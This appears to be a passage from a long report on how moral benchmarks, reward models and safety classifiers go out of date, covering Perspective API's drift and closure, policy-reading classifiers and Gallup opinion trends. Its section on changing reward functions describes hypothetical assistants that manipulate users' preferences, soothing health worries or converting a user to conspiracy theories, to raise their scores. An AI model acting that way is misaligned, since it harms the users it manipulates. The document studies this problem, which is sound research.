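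Several of these causes push the model's scores in one direction, for example towards leniency. An auditor can test for them by including 100 pairs on which people's preferences have reversed towards strictness and 100 on which they have reversed towards leniency. A model with outdated preferences should score about 25% on each group. If it scores 5% on the first group and 45% on the second, the average is still 25%, but a general bias towards lenient answers probably explains much of the problem. Balancing the lengths of the preferred answers in the same way would rule out a simple bias towards longer text.

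### What the base model contributes

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and some of that model's training text is much older than the preference pairs. An old norm could therefore come from the base model even if every preference label is recent.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that base models have a lasting effect on the reward models built from them. They examined how ten open reward models ranked words in response to 54 short prompts. Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The original language models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words.

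The reward models came from different developers, so the team also trained its own from one small Llama model and one small Gemma model, using identical data and settings. The gap between them was widest at the start and narrowed as they trained on about 77,000 preference pairs. It stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed.

In further experiments, the gap shrank with more data and became small at roughly 100,000 pairs or more. But reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs, and another team's Llama and Gemma models differed clearly after more than 630,000. That team had used a training method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, which may also have preserved its leanings.

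This could limit what relabelling achieves, although the study doesn't measure that limit. It compared models with one another, not with people from different years, and it looked at single words rather than moral verdicts. The preference data was also general. A few thousand new pairs about one subject might change how a model scores that subject much faster than 100,000 general pairs changed the ranking of "love" and "success".

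An auditor can check whether the base model is the cause by training two reward models on the same old pairs, from different base models. If both score about 25% on the reversed pairs, the preference data is the more likely cause. If one scores 25% and the other 45%, the choice of base model matters a good deal. The check isn't conclusive, because both base models may have been trained on much of the same old text.

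### Retraining and testing again

Before retraining, the auditor should divide the reversed pairs by subject matter and set some aside for the final test. Two pairs about the same question are similar enough that the model could learn the answer from one and repeat it on the other. But the new training data has to cover the broader subjects in the final test, since a model can't learn about a change that isn't in its data.

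The developer then trains a new version from the same base model, replacing old labels with new ones on the affected subjects. If enough recent pairs exist, the developer can instead give older pairs less weight. A comparison version should receive the same number of new labels, but only on subjects where preferences haven't changed. Without it, the developer couldn't tell whether an improvement came from newer preferences or from more careful labelling.

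The results might look like this:

| Version | Control pairs | Reversed pairs set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 25% |
| New labels on unchanged subjects | 77% | 26% |
| New labels on affected subjects | 75% | 70% |

Here the newer preferences account for nearly all of the improvement. By the earlier formula, the last version agrees with current raters on about 90% of the reversed pairs, and it does no worse than before on the control pairs. With 100 held-out pairs, the margin of error on the 70% figure is about 9 points, so the result is clear even though the test is small.

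If the score had stopped at 45%, old pairs on related subjects might still have outnumbered the new ones, or the base model might have favoured the old view. Training a version on the new pairs alone would help to separate these causes. If that version reaches 70%, the old pairs were keeping the score down. If it also stops at 45%, the cause is probably the base model or a shortage of new pairs, and adding more new pairs would show which.

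Repairing a reward model doesn't change chatbots already trained with the old version. Developers have to retrain those chatbots with the new scores and then test their answers on the same subjects.

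## Keeping safety classifiers current

A reward model affects people only through the chatbot it helped to train, but platforms use safety classifiers directly to hide or remove people's posts. Researchers also use the classifiers' scores to measure how hostile a forum or a language model is. Platforms want a classifier to follow their current rules, while researchers want its scores to be comparable from year to year. An update that helps platforms can therefore leave researchers with new scores that they can't compare with their old ones, as happened with Perspective API.

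### One service for moderation and research

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective in 2017 as a free service that scored short texts from 0 to 1 on each of several attributes, such as threat, insult and toxicity. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Perspective returned scores in about a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems.

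Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, which was reasonable because slurs and coded language keep changing. But it published no version numbers or change logs, and users couldn't request an earlier version. It announced some updates in an online group but warned there that it couldn't announce them all. A researcher who scored the same text in 2020 and 2023 could get different numbers with no sign that they came from different models.

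### The same prompts in 2020 and 2023

RealToxicityPrompts, a test of how readily language models produce toxic text, depends heavily on Perspective. It uses about 100,000 sentences from the web, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Testers give the prompts to a language model and use Perspective to score the output.

The dataset's creators scored its sentences with a toxicity-scoring API before September 2020. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same text with that API in February 2023.

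| | Before September 2020 | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Average toxicity of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Average toxicity of continuations | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Prompts above 0.5, the usual cut-off for "toxic" | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Whole sentences at 0.75 or above | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

The paper reports a 49% fall in toxic prompts, but its own counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed the other way.

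The largest changes look like corrected mistakes rather than a change in standards. The old model scored a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, at 0.87 and "Are you developing an IoT product" at 0.78. The new model scored them at 0.01 and 0.02. It also caught obscene compound words that the old one had missed.

These are the extreme cases, though. Many of the 10,000 prompts contain words such as "black", "white" and "sex", and for those prompts the update could have removed a bias, shifted the standard or done both. Researchers would need human judgments of them from both dates to find out which.

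The update also changed how language models compared with one another. HELM, a public ranking that began in November 2022, kept the toxicity scores each model had received when it joined. In April 2023 Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored answers of all 37 models. The share of toxic answers changed for 13 of them, which led to 24 changes of rank, since a model's rank can also change when other models' scores do. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place, although its share of toxic answers fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%.

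Research on making models less toxic had the same problem. The paper on one method, UDDIA, took the scores for other methods from an earlier paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything only months after publication, UDDIA's main toxicity score fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. But UDDIA compared less favorably with the other methods than before, because the original comparison had mixed scores from different versions of Perspective.

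### Closure, archive and ten requirements

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw explains that AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. It won't help users move to another tool.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers tested it against other classifiers in 83 of them, used it to evaluate language models in 61, to study online discussion in 50 and to filter training text in 29, and criticised the tool itself in 18. The true total is probably higher, since the team couldn't obtain the full text of 57 papers. After the closure, nobody will be able to repeat these papers' measurements with the original tool.

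Some developers used Perspective within the same project to remove "toxic" text from the training data, label data for new classifiers and then grade the finished models. Those grades can't show where Perspective's own standard is wrong or outdated.

Hartmann and colleagues saved what they could by running 77 public datasets through the service between 22 May and 28 August 2026. They published 5,897,618 scored records, each with the time of the request. They left out the texts, so users have to match the scores to the original datasets. The archive covers RealToxicityPrompts, which now has scores from 2020, 2023 and 2026. It also covers nearly all of Civil Comments, so users can compare the 2026 scores with human labels from 2017 and 2022.

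The archive may cover more than one version of Perspective, since Jigsaw could have retrained the model during those three months. The time of each request is the only clue to which version processed it.

The paper also sets out ten requirements for any shared tool that replaces Perspective:

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A citable version for every release, and a record of the model, data and metric behind each result |
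| Validity | A statement of what the tool measures and where it stops applying |
| Contextuality | Scores that take account of who is speaking, to whom, and what came before |
| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree |
| Multilinguality | Separate tests for each language |
| Independence | Open-source code, no control by one company, and separation from the systems it evaluates |
| Transparency | Public weights, training data and annotation rules |
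| Legitimacy | A definition developed with the affected communities, with their disagreements kept on record |
| Accountability | Continuous outside audits, with published findings and fixes |
| Sustainability | Several funders, so that no single one can end the service by leaving |

Hartmann and colleagues know of no available classifier that meets both of the first two requirements. They report that OpenAI's moderation service offers a model name ending in "latest", and that the model it refers to may change. They based their list of requirements on the failures of one tool and haven't tested it on a new one. They add that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published more about Perspective than its competitors did about their own tools.

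None of the ten sets a date for asking people to judge texts again, so a classifier could have a citable version and open data but keep its 2017 labels forever. The paper does mention, when discussing money, that such a tool needs revalidating as language changes.

### Classifiers that never change

Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues call the most used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on data from three competitions that Jigsaw ran. Anyone can download a copy and get the same scores from it in ten years' time, but those scores won't reflect any change in what people think of the texts.

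A frozen classifier keeps applying old norms, but if a provider updates it without notice, new results can't be compared with past ones. A provider can avoid both problems by releasing each update under a new name and keeping the old versions available as pinned versions, which are fixed copies that users can request by name. A platform's filter can always use the newest version, but a researcher should name one version and use it throughout a study.

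The cut-off for a violation belongs in the record too. At a cut-off of 0.5, Perspective marked 22% of the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts as toxic in 2020 and 12% in 2023. A platform that chose 0.5 because its moderators could review about a fifth of such texts would have needed a lower cut-off after the update to keep flagging that share.

Users also need a way to notice updates that the provider doesn't announce. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that the maintainers of a ranking like HELM keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If those scores change, the earlier models need rescoring too, or at least a warning beside their results.

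The fixed set can be small. People often contradict their own earlier judgments, but an unchanged classifier normally gives the same text the same score, so there is little noise to average out. If an update changes the verdict on a share $q$ of texts, the chance that a random set of $n$ texts includes at least one of them is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

Between 2020 and 2023, the verdict changed on about 10% of the prompts, so a set of 30 texts would have had about a 96% chance of detecting the change. Detecting an update that affects 1% of texts with 95% probability would take 300. Comparing scores instead of verdicts would reveal even smaller changes. The set should include texts on subjects where norms may be moving, because a random sample might contain hardly any.

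The set shows that something has changed but not whether the change is an improvement. For that, the provider needs an overlap run at each update, with the old and new versions scoring the same texts, as when a benchmark gets a new answer key. People then judge a sample of the texts on which the two versions disagree. If earlier human labels exist as well, they help to explain the disagreement:

| Earlier annotators agreed with | Current annotators agree with | Likely explanation |
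|---|---|---|
| New version | New version | The update corrected a mistake |
| Old version | New version | The update followed a change in norms or rules |
| Old version | Old version | The update introduced a mistake |
| New version | Old version | The update brought back an outdated verdict |

The sentence about the football club would belong in the first row. As with benchmark versions, researchers can replace mistaken scores but should keep those that measured an older standard.

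When a company closes a hosted classifier, users lose every version, including any they had pinned, so a classifier with downloadable weights is safer for research that has to be repeated years later.

### A rule that changed overnight

On 7 January 2025, Meta rewrote its hate speech policy and renamed it "Hateful Conduct". The new text explicitly allows users to call people mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation, so a label that correctly marked such a post as a violation on 6 January was wrong the next day.

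Meta's rule on these posts changed at once, but public opinion can't have reversed in a day. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that the old restrictions were out of touch with mainstream discourse. Even if he was right, opinion would have drifted over years. Meta therefore needed to update its classifiers, but the rule change was no reason to update a benchmark of what people find hateful.

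When a policy changes, a team can retrain its safety classifier on new labels or on data generated from the new rules, or use a classifier that reads the policy each time it judges a text.

### Retraining on new labels

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a classifier trained on labelled texts is never given the policy itself. The classifier infers a rule from what the labelled violations have in common, so it has to be retrained when the policy changes.

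After a change like Meta's, the team would find the training posts that fall under the revised clause, relabel them, add new examples and retrain the classifier. If three people each judged 20,000 posts at 20 seconds a post, the work would take about 333 hours in total and cost about £5,300 at the £16 an hour that Vidgen and colleagues paid their annotators. Training the annotators and checking their work would cost extra.

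OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels are still sometimes more accurate than its new policy-reading model. It gives no figures, but the claim is probably reliable because OpenAI has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product.

Old judgments stay in the training data wherever nobody has reviewed them. If 3,000 posts fall under the changed clause and the team finds only 2,400, the classifier is still trained on the old rule through the other 600. Continuing to train the old classifier can preserve more of the old judgments, because its weights already reflect them. Starting again from the base language model avoids that, although the base model has its own biases.

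### Generating training data from the rules

Software can do much of the labelling once the rules are clear enough. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, describe how they made training data this way for a small classifier:

1. People write a policy, and a language model rewords it while keeping the meaning.
2. A labelling tool built on GPT-4 applies both wordings to the same texts.
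3. People review the texts that got different labels, correct the labels and rewrite whatever was unclear in the policy.
4. They repeat this until the two sets of labels match closely, with an F1 score above 0.9.

The team then wrote stricter and looser versions of each policy, up to about 25 per subject, and labelled the same texts under the different versions. A post that breaks a broad rule against demeaning remarks may be fine under a narrow rule against threats. A model trained on both labels can't learn one fixed verdict for the post, so it has to use the policy supplied with the post.

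CoPE takes a policy as input, and a team could also use labels made this way to retrain an ordinary classifier. After a policy revision, people would edit the affected clause, rerun the labelling tool and review the mismatches. Chakrabarti and colleagues say this saves a great deal of labelling but is still time-consuming. CoPE has 9 billion parameters and runs on a single consumer-grade graphics card.

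These are some of the F1 scores they report:

| Model | Hate speech, team's own test | Hate speech, outside test (ETHOS) | Harassment, team's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE | 91% | 84% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 84% | 30% |
| ShieldGemma | 80% | 82% | 52% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 74% | 83% | not reported |

CoPE clearly beats the other models on the team's own hate-speech test, but on the outside test all four models score within two points of each other. The team kept the test texts and policy versions out of training, but it labelled the training and test data by the same process, which may have favoured CoPE. The two lead authors also work for Zentropi, the company behind the model.

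The labelling tool can introduce outdated judgments of its own. In *Digital Guardians*, people review only the disputed labels, so nobody notices if GPT-4 gives the same outdated verdict under both wordings of the policy.

The method also needs rules that different people apply in the same way. Chakrabarti and colleagues required agreement of at least 0.9 between readers, a level that some subjective categories may never reach.

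*SingGuard* (2026), which covers images as well as text, uses a similar approach. Its developers change the active rules, recompute the correct label for each example, and discard or revise examples whose label doesn't fit the new rules. They do this because putting a new policy in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a classifier will change its verdict.

### Giving the classifier the policy

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025. The model takes a policy and a text, reasons step by step about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict. A team using the model can update the rules by editing the policy, without new labels or training, and the next verdict can follow the new rule.

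It still needs testing. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6% on an internal test of accuracy with several policies at once, compared with 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5 Thinking. These scores understate accuracy on each policy, because an answer counts only if it is right under every policy. A model that was right 92.6% of the time on each of ten independent policies would also score about 46%.

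On texts that OpenAI labelled and published in 2022, both model sizes reached an F1 of 82.9%. OpenAI tested them with its internal policies but adapted one to account for later changes, presumably to fit the older labels. At least one policy had therefore stopped matching the labels within about three years. A classifier that takes a written policy as input is convenient here, because a team can save the 2022 rules and apply them to old data while using the current rules for new posts.

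Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested general-purpose models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. They gave the models Bluesky's policy in varying detail and compared the models' verdicts with their own. On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 with the full policy had an F1 of 0.60, the open model Gemma 4 had 0.52, and Bluesky's own moderation system had 0.22. Detailed rules helped, roughly halving the number of posts the models flagged. Only about 27 of the random posts were violations, so a few posts could change these scores substantially.

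The team also tried showing the models past moderation decisions instead of written rules. Gemini 3.5 did almost as well, with an F1 of 0.59, but at 2.7 times the cost. After a policy change, past decisions on the affected subject would also reflect the old rule until someone replaced them.

Computing cost is the main drawback of having a model read a policy for every post. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard fits on one H100, a high-end data-centre chip, according to OpenAI's model page, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. In some recent launches, OpenAI spent up to 16% of its computing power on safety reasoning. With the full Bluesky policy, the commercial models cost Majumdar and colleagues up to $49 and $63 for the 4,000 posts, or up to 1.2 and 1.6 cents each. At those rates, Perspective's peak of 500 million requests a day would cost $6 million to $8 million daily, although Perspective scored short texts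 and many of these posts had images. Meta's policy is also nearly nine times as long as Bluesky's.

OpenAI saves money by having small, fast classifiers choose which texts the reasoning model reviews. But those classifiers learned from earlier labels. This does little harm when a rule becomes more lenient, because the reasoning model can clear whatever they flag, but when a rule becomes stricter, they may pass newly banned texts without review. The team then has to retrain the classifiers too, or send a random sample of the passed texts to the reasoning model to find what they miss.

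### Old verdicts under a new policy

A classifier can receive a new policy as input and still return the old verdict. A direct test is to remove only the rule that a text breaks. The text is then allowed, so the verdict should change.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, ran this test on three systems. The small general-purpose model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict correctly in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned step by step first. DynaGuard-8B was correct in only 36%, although Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, designed it to apply policies that users write. DynaGuard was the most accurate of the models with the rules in their original order, at 81.7%, but lost 7.4 points when the researchers reordered them. A good score on an ordinary test therefore doesn't show that a classifier is following the policy.

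Li and colleagues offer their own classifier, LPG, as a remedy. It reasons in a compressed internal form, then names the rule that the text breaks. But it failed a similar test in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026), which used legal and regulatory rules instead of hate speech rules. LPG named the right clause 91% to 95% of the time, yet its verdicts barely changed when the researchers replaced that clause with a permissive one.

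Sadhu and colleagues give the example of a company that must delete personal data within 90 days but keeps it for 400. A classifier correctly flags the case, but still flags it when the rule is removed. Deleting or swapping the rule left accuracy unchanged for every fast classifier they tested, and only step-by-step reasoning avoided the problem. Some of the fast classifiers, such as Llama Guard 3, have fixed categories and never receive the rule, so they couldn't have passed this test.

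This makes gpt-oss-safeguard more promising than the fast classifiers, since it also reasons step by step. But OpenAI's report measures accuracy under given policies and doesn't test what happens when the policy changes. Majumdar and colleagues also leave that question open.

Training a classifier on one fixed set of categories seems to make it harder to adapt to a new policy. In the Bluesky tests, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 on random posts with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model it came from, reached 0.44 with the same policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports a similar weakness in image classifiers, which often recognise risky content but don't reliably follow a changed policy.

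A team can run its own check before a new policy takes effect. For a change like Meta's, it would collect 200 posts that the old policy banned and the new one allows, and 200 that both ban. The classifier judges all 400 under each policy. Its verdict should change on the first 200 and stay the same on the rest. If it correctly changes on only 72 of the first group, as DynaGuard's 36% would suggest, the other 128 posts still don't get the treatment the new policy requires.

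If the changed rule affects only 1% of posts, overall accuracy would hardly show the failure. If the check fails, the team can reword the clause, add examples of posts that are now allowed or have the model reason for longer. If none of that works, the team has to retrain the classifier on the affected posts, even though the classifier reads the policy.

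## Whether newer labels should replace older ones

When a platform rewrites its content policy, as Meta did in 2025, the new rules determine which labels its classifier needs. A moral benchmark or a reward model usually has no such rulebook. If most people called an act wrong in 2019 and acceptable in 2024, somebody has to decide which judgment the labels should reflect, and they can't do that just by measuring the change more precisely.

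The argument for replacing older labels is that a system should be accountable to the people it now serves, who have to live with its answers. But opinion can also change because of a panic, a backlash or pressure to conform, and people may want to keep the older labels as a moral standard that doesn't change with it. Both arguments are reasonable, but they apply to different uses of a benchmark.

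### Reporting opinion or setting a standard

People use a benchmark descriptively when they treat its labels as a record of what some group thinks, and normatively when they treat them as a standard for what is right.

When a benchmark describes what people think and its owner presents it as current, newer labels should replace older ones, whatever caused opinions to change. If a panic leads 60% of people to call an act wrong, 60% is the correct figure, even if the panic was foolish. The older labels remain correct as a record of the year they were collected.

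In normative use, a new poll result is not enough to change a label, because majorities can be wrong, including the one that supported the old label. In 2001, 53% of Americans told the polling company Gallup that "homosexual behavior" was morally wrong. A team that kept that label today to avoid following public opinion would still be following the public opinion of 2001. Anyone who defends an old label as right needs a reason other than its former popularity.

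Most Americans don't seem to regard the present as a moral standard either. In May 2026, 56% rated the country's moral values as poor, up from 44% a year earlier, and only 12% called them good or excellent (Gallup, 2026). Some respondents may have been rating how people behave rather than what they believe.

ETHICS could be used to measure either agreement with public opinion or moral correctness, since it collects verdicts on which people strongly agreed and offers them as values for AI to follow. Dataset owners can avoid confusing the two uses by stating the intended one next to the version number. A new survey can refute the claim "matches the majority of US adults in 2026" but not the claim "gives the right answer."

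### A judgment that rose and then fell

Gallup has asked US adults every May since 2001 whether they personally believe that various acts are morally acceptable or morally wrong. These figures come from Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2026):

| Year | Gay or lesbian relations: acceptable / wrong | Abortion: acceptable / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 40% / 53% | 42% / 45% |
| 2008 | 48% / 48% | 40% / 48% |
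| 2019 | 63% / 35% | 42% / 50% |
| 2022 | 71% / 25% | 52% / 38% |
| 2024 | 64% / 33% | 54% / 37% |
| 2026 | 62% / 33% | 49% / 41% |

Acceptance of gay or lesbian relations rose by 31 percentage points in the 21 years to 2022, then fell by nine points in the next four. The fall doesn't change a label that records only the majority view, but a label that records the share of people who accept these relations would be nine points too high if nobody had updated it since 2022.

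Gallup changed its wording from "homosexual behavior" (until 2004) to "homosexual relations" (2006 to 2008) and then to "gay or lesbian relations" (from 2009). "Acceptable" first became the more common answer in 2009, so the new wording may have contributed to that shift. It can't explain the further rise of 22 points up to 2022.

The label for abortion depends on both the refresh date and the rule for assigning labels. More people said "wrong" than "acceptable" in 2019, a majority said "acceptable" in 2022 and 2024, and neither answer had a majority in 2026. If a team had relabelled the item every year and recorded a verdict only when more than half of respondents gave it, the label would have changed 12 times between 2001 and 2026, based on the published percentages, mostly between "wrong" and no label. If the team had instead recorded the more common answer, the label would have been "wrong"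 until 2020, apart from a tie in 2015, and "acceptable" from 2021.

A team could also wait until one side has had a majority in three surveys in a row before changing a label. The abortion label would then have changed only once, to "acceptable" in 2024, a year before that majority disappeared. For gay or lesbian relations, the same rule would have delayed a lasting change by two years, from 2010 to 2012. Waiting prevents most of the back-and-forth changes with little delay, but the team still can't tell whether a change will last.

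Some of the recent change in views on abortion may be chance. About 750 people answered each question in 2026, so the margin of error is 5 points on each percentage and almost 10 on the gap between the two answers. The fall from 54% to 49% is therefore within sampling error. *Dobbs' Lasting Impact on Abortion* (Hogenboom-Jones, 2026), a Gallup article, describes views on the morality of abortion as generally consistent since 2022.

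The choice of respondents makes a larger difference than the choice of year. Gallup's 2026 survey found that 68% of people aged 18 to 34 considered abortion morally acceptable. Among those aged 55 and over, 37% considered it acceptable and 52% called it wrong. Even in the same month, a benchmark team with only young annotators would get the opposite label from a team with only older ones.

### Good and bad reasons for a change

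People who agree on the figures can still disagree about whether a change is progress. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that acceptance of five of the 20 behaviours in its survey, including birth control, gambling and having a baby outside marriage, fell by six to nine points in the year to May 2026. The news site Axios wrote of a "puritanical streak", while a Catholic bishop welcomed a trend towards "more sound moral reasoning" (Zeale, 2026).

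The fall in acceptance of gay and lesbian relations looks more like a backlash, but the evidence is indirect. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) shows that acceptance fell after 2022 by 21 points among Republicans, to 35%, and by eight among independents, with no meaningful change among Democrats. According to the article, this happened while conservative leaders were campaigning against diversity programmes. Political influence is therefore plausible, but political leaders and movements presumably influenced some of the earlier rise too. A reviewer who accepts the rise and dismisses the fall needs a test that doesn't depend on which direction they prefer.

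How long a change in opinion lasts isn't a good test of its merits, and nobody knows at the time how long it will last. Opinion on abortion shifted in May 2022, just after the leak of a draft Supreme Court ruling that ended the constitutional right to it. Hogenboom-Jones reports that the shift has held for four years, though at the time it could have been a brief reaction. A separate survey found that support for legal abortion among white Catholics fell from 62% in 2024 to 57% in 2025. Scholars connected with that survey told Religion News Service (2026) that it was too early to say whether this shift would last. One suggested that changes in the law can change people's values.

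Keswani and colleagues say that an AI system should follow legitimate changes in people's judgments, such as those that come from thinking more about a question, and ignore changes that come from fatigue or wandering attention. In the kidney study, the earlier choices are therefore the better guide if participants simplified their decisions because they were tired, but the later ones are better if participants were working out what they believed.

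Some participants may not have settled views. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving them more cases and waiting for their preferences to form. Others may want to weigh every case afresh, and a developer could follow their current choices while pointing out inconsistencies. The recorded choices don't show which kind of person made them, so the researchers recommend also asking for reasons. Benchmark teams could ask each time they re-collect labels. People don't always know why they changed their minds, but a stated reason at least gives a reviewer something to assess.

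### Which self should judge

The question is harder when an AI system itself causes the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food anyway. If the assistant was built to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn to soothe her worries about her health, because that works better than nagging her. Alice would then be truly satisfied with a result that would have horrified her at the start.

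In the formal version, a person's state of mind $\theta$ determines how they score each action. The system tries to maximise the total

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is what the system does, $R_\theta$ is the score from a person in state $\theta$, and $H$ is the number of steps. Ordinary training methods treat $\theta$ as fixed. If it changes, the developer has to choose which $\theta$ does the scoring. Carroll and colleagues compare eight choices and find a serious flaw in each. Six of them have a rough counterpart in the handling of dated labels, although the paper doesn't draw that comparison:

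| Who does the scoring | Counterpart for labels | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The person at the start | Keep the old labels | Locks in early views |
| The person at each moment | Use the labels current at each step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Relabel everything by the newest views | Ignores all earlier objections |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | Use only raters whom AI hasn't influenced | Rules out improvement through AI |
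| One privileged state of mind | Set a normative standard | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every possible state of mind, with a veto | Act only where old and new labels allow it | Often permits nothing |

Another example shows the problem with the second row. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first time a system shows him one, he scores it −100. The exposure turns him into a believer, and he scores every later one +100. After three steps the total is +100, and it keeps growing. A system that maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each moment will therefore convert him, although he objected at the start.

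Freezing Bob's first preferences works if he starts out sceptical of conspiracy theories. If he starts out believing them, the system keeps showing them to him and draws him back if he loses interest. Collecting his preferences again from time to time may not help, because he will ask for more conspiracy theories while he still believes them. The main risk of relying on re-collection is that new labels can accurately record what people now want without showing whether the old system made them want it.

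The formula can't show whether the influence was bad, because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, the same numbers could describe a change that most people would welcome. A teacher, for example, may lead a pupil to value something the pupil once disliked. Their proposal in the last row avoids the problem by allowing an action only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every state of mind. In Bob's case, the only option allowed is doing nothing. On a moral question where opinion has reversed, a chatbot under a similar rule might have to describe both views and endorse neither.

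These are toy examples about individuals, so they show that each approach can fail but not how often. Carroll and colleagues think the model could be extended to a society's changing norms, but leave that to later work.

### When a model influences its next labels

Chatbots could create the same problem for a whole population. A developer trains a model on people's judgments, the model repeats them to millions of users, and the developer then collects new judgments from people who have used it. Suppose 40% of people would call an act wrong if they had never used a chatbot, and the chatbot always calls it wrong. If one person in five adopts the chatbot's verdict, the share rises to 52%, which reverses the majority in the next round of labels.

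Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that such a loop can fix a population's beliefs in place. In their mathematical model, each person estimates an unknown number from private measurements and from an AI's estimate, which the AI builds from everybody's estimates. People treat the AI as an independent source, so they count their own earlier views twice. If $\lambda_1$ is how far the AI trusts each person, $\lambda_2$ is how far each person trusts the AI, and $N$ is the number of people plus the AI, the errors feed on themselves when

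$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1.$$

With 100 people, the group grows confident in a wrong answer if both trust levels exceed 0.1, where 1 means trusting the other's view as much as one's own. Below the threshold, it finds the right answer. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each voice less as a group grows, so the condition may be harder to meet in a large population than it looks.

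They also ran a simulation in which 100 software agents held views on topics from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised those views. On all four topics the agents converged near one end of the scale. The result is weak evidence about people, because the same small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played all the agents and the authority.

The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations from a website that offered free access to ChatGPT models, and measured how varied users' messages were on moral, political and religious subjects. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards at each of the three model updates they could test. When they followed individual heavy users to rule out changes in who used the site, the effect of updates on the study's main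 measure was no longer statistically significant ($p = 0.07$).

The researchers call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why variety fell after the updates. The variety of subjects users write about is also a poor measure of their moral opinions, because they can write about fewer things without changing their minds about any of them. Other experiments that Qiu and colleagues cite show chatbots and writing assistants shifting people's opinions, so that half of the loop is well supported. Nobody seems to have shown the whole loop in a moral dataset.

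The possibility that chatbots have changed people's moral judgments is a good reason to keep old labels. Judgments collected before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, such as those in Social Chemistry, come from people ChatGPT can't have influenced, and no one can collect them again. In new rounds, teams could ask annotators how often they use chatbots and compare heavy users with people who rarely use them. A difference wouldn't prove influence, since the two groups differ in other ways, but if both groups' judgments had shifted equally from the old labels, chatbots would be a less likely cause.

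### Four ways to decide

**Automatic replacement** is quick and leaves no room for a reviewer's bias. It suits a descriptive benchmark meant to report current opinion, provided the team checks that changed labels don't just reflect chance. In a normative benchmark, any moral panic that changed people's labels would also change which answers count as correct. Giving older preference pairs less weight is a gradual form of the same policy, so a developer who does this is already favoring newer judgments.

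Keeping both older and newer labels, each marked with its date, takes little extra work once a team has collected them, and it lets users choose the year that fits their question. This is the best arrangement for descriptive use, but the developer of a reward model must still choose which labels to train on.

Expert reviewers can ask why opinion moved and reject changes driven by panic, but they may also keep the labels they like. A team can limit this bias by writing down its grounds for rejecting changes before it sees the new results, applying them equally to changes in either direction, and publishing its reasons with the counts.

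**Public input** lets people explain their answers and help shape the rules, which a poll does not. It is the hardest of the four to do well, as OpenAI found in 2025.

### OpenAI's public survey

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and the company's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as evolving. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries to judge model behaviour on subjects where values differ. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each person reviewed five to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking.

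OpenAI compared these rankings with those of a reasoning model instructed to apply the Model Spec. The two agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% isn't an exact measure of support for the Model Spec, because the reasoning model had itself learned from data on human preferences and may have agreed with the participants partly for that reason.

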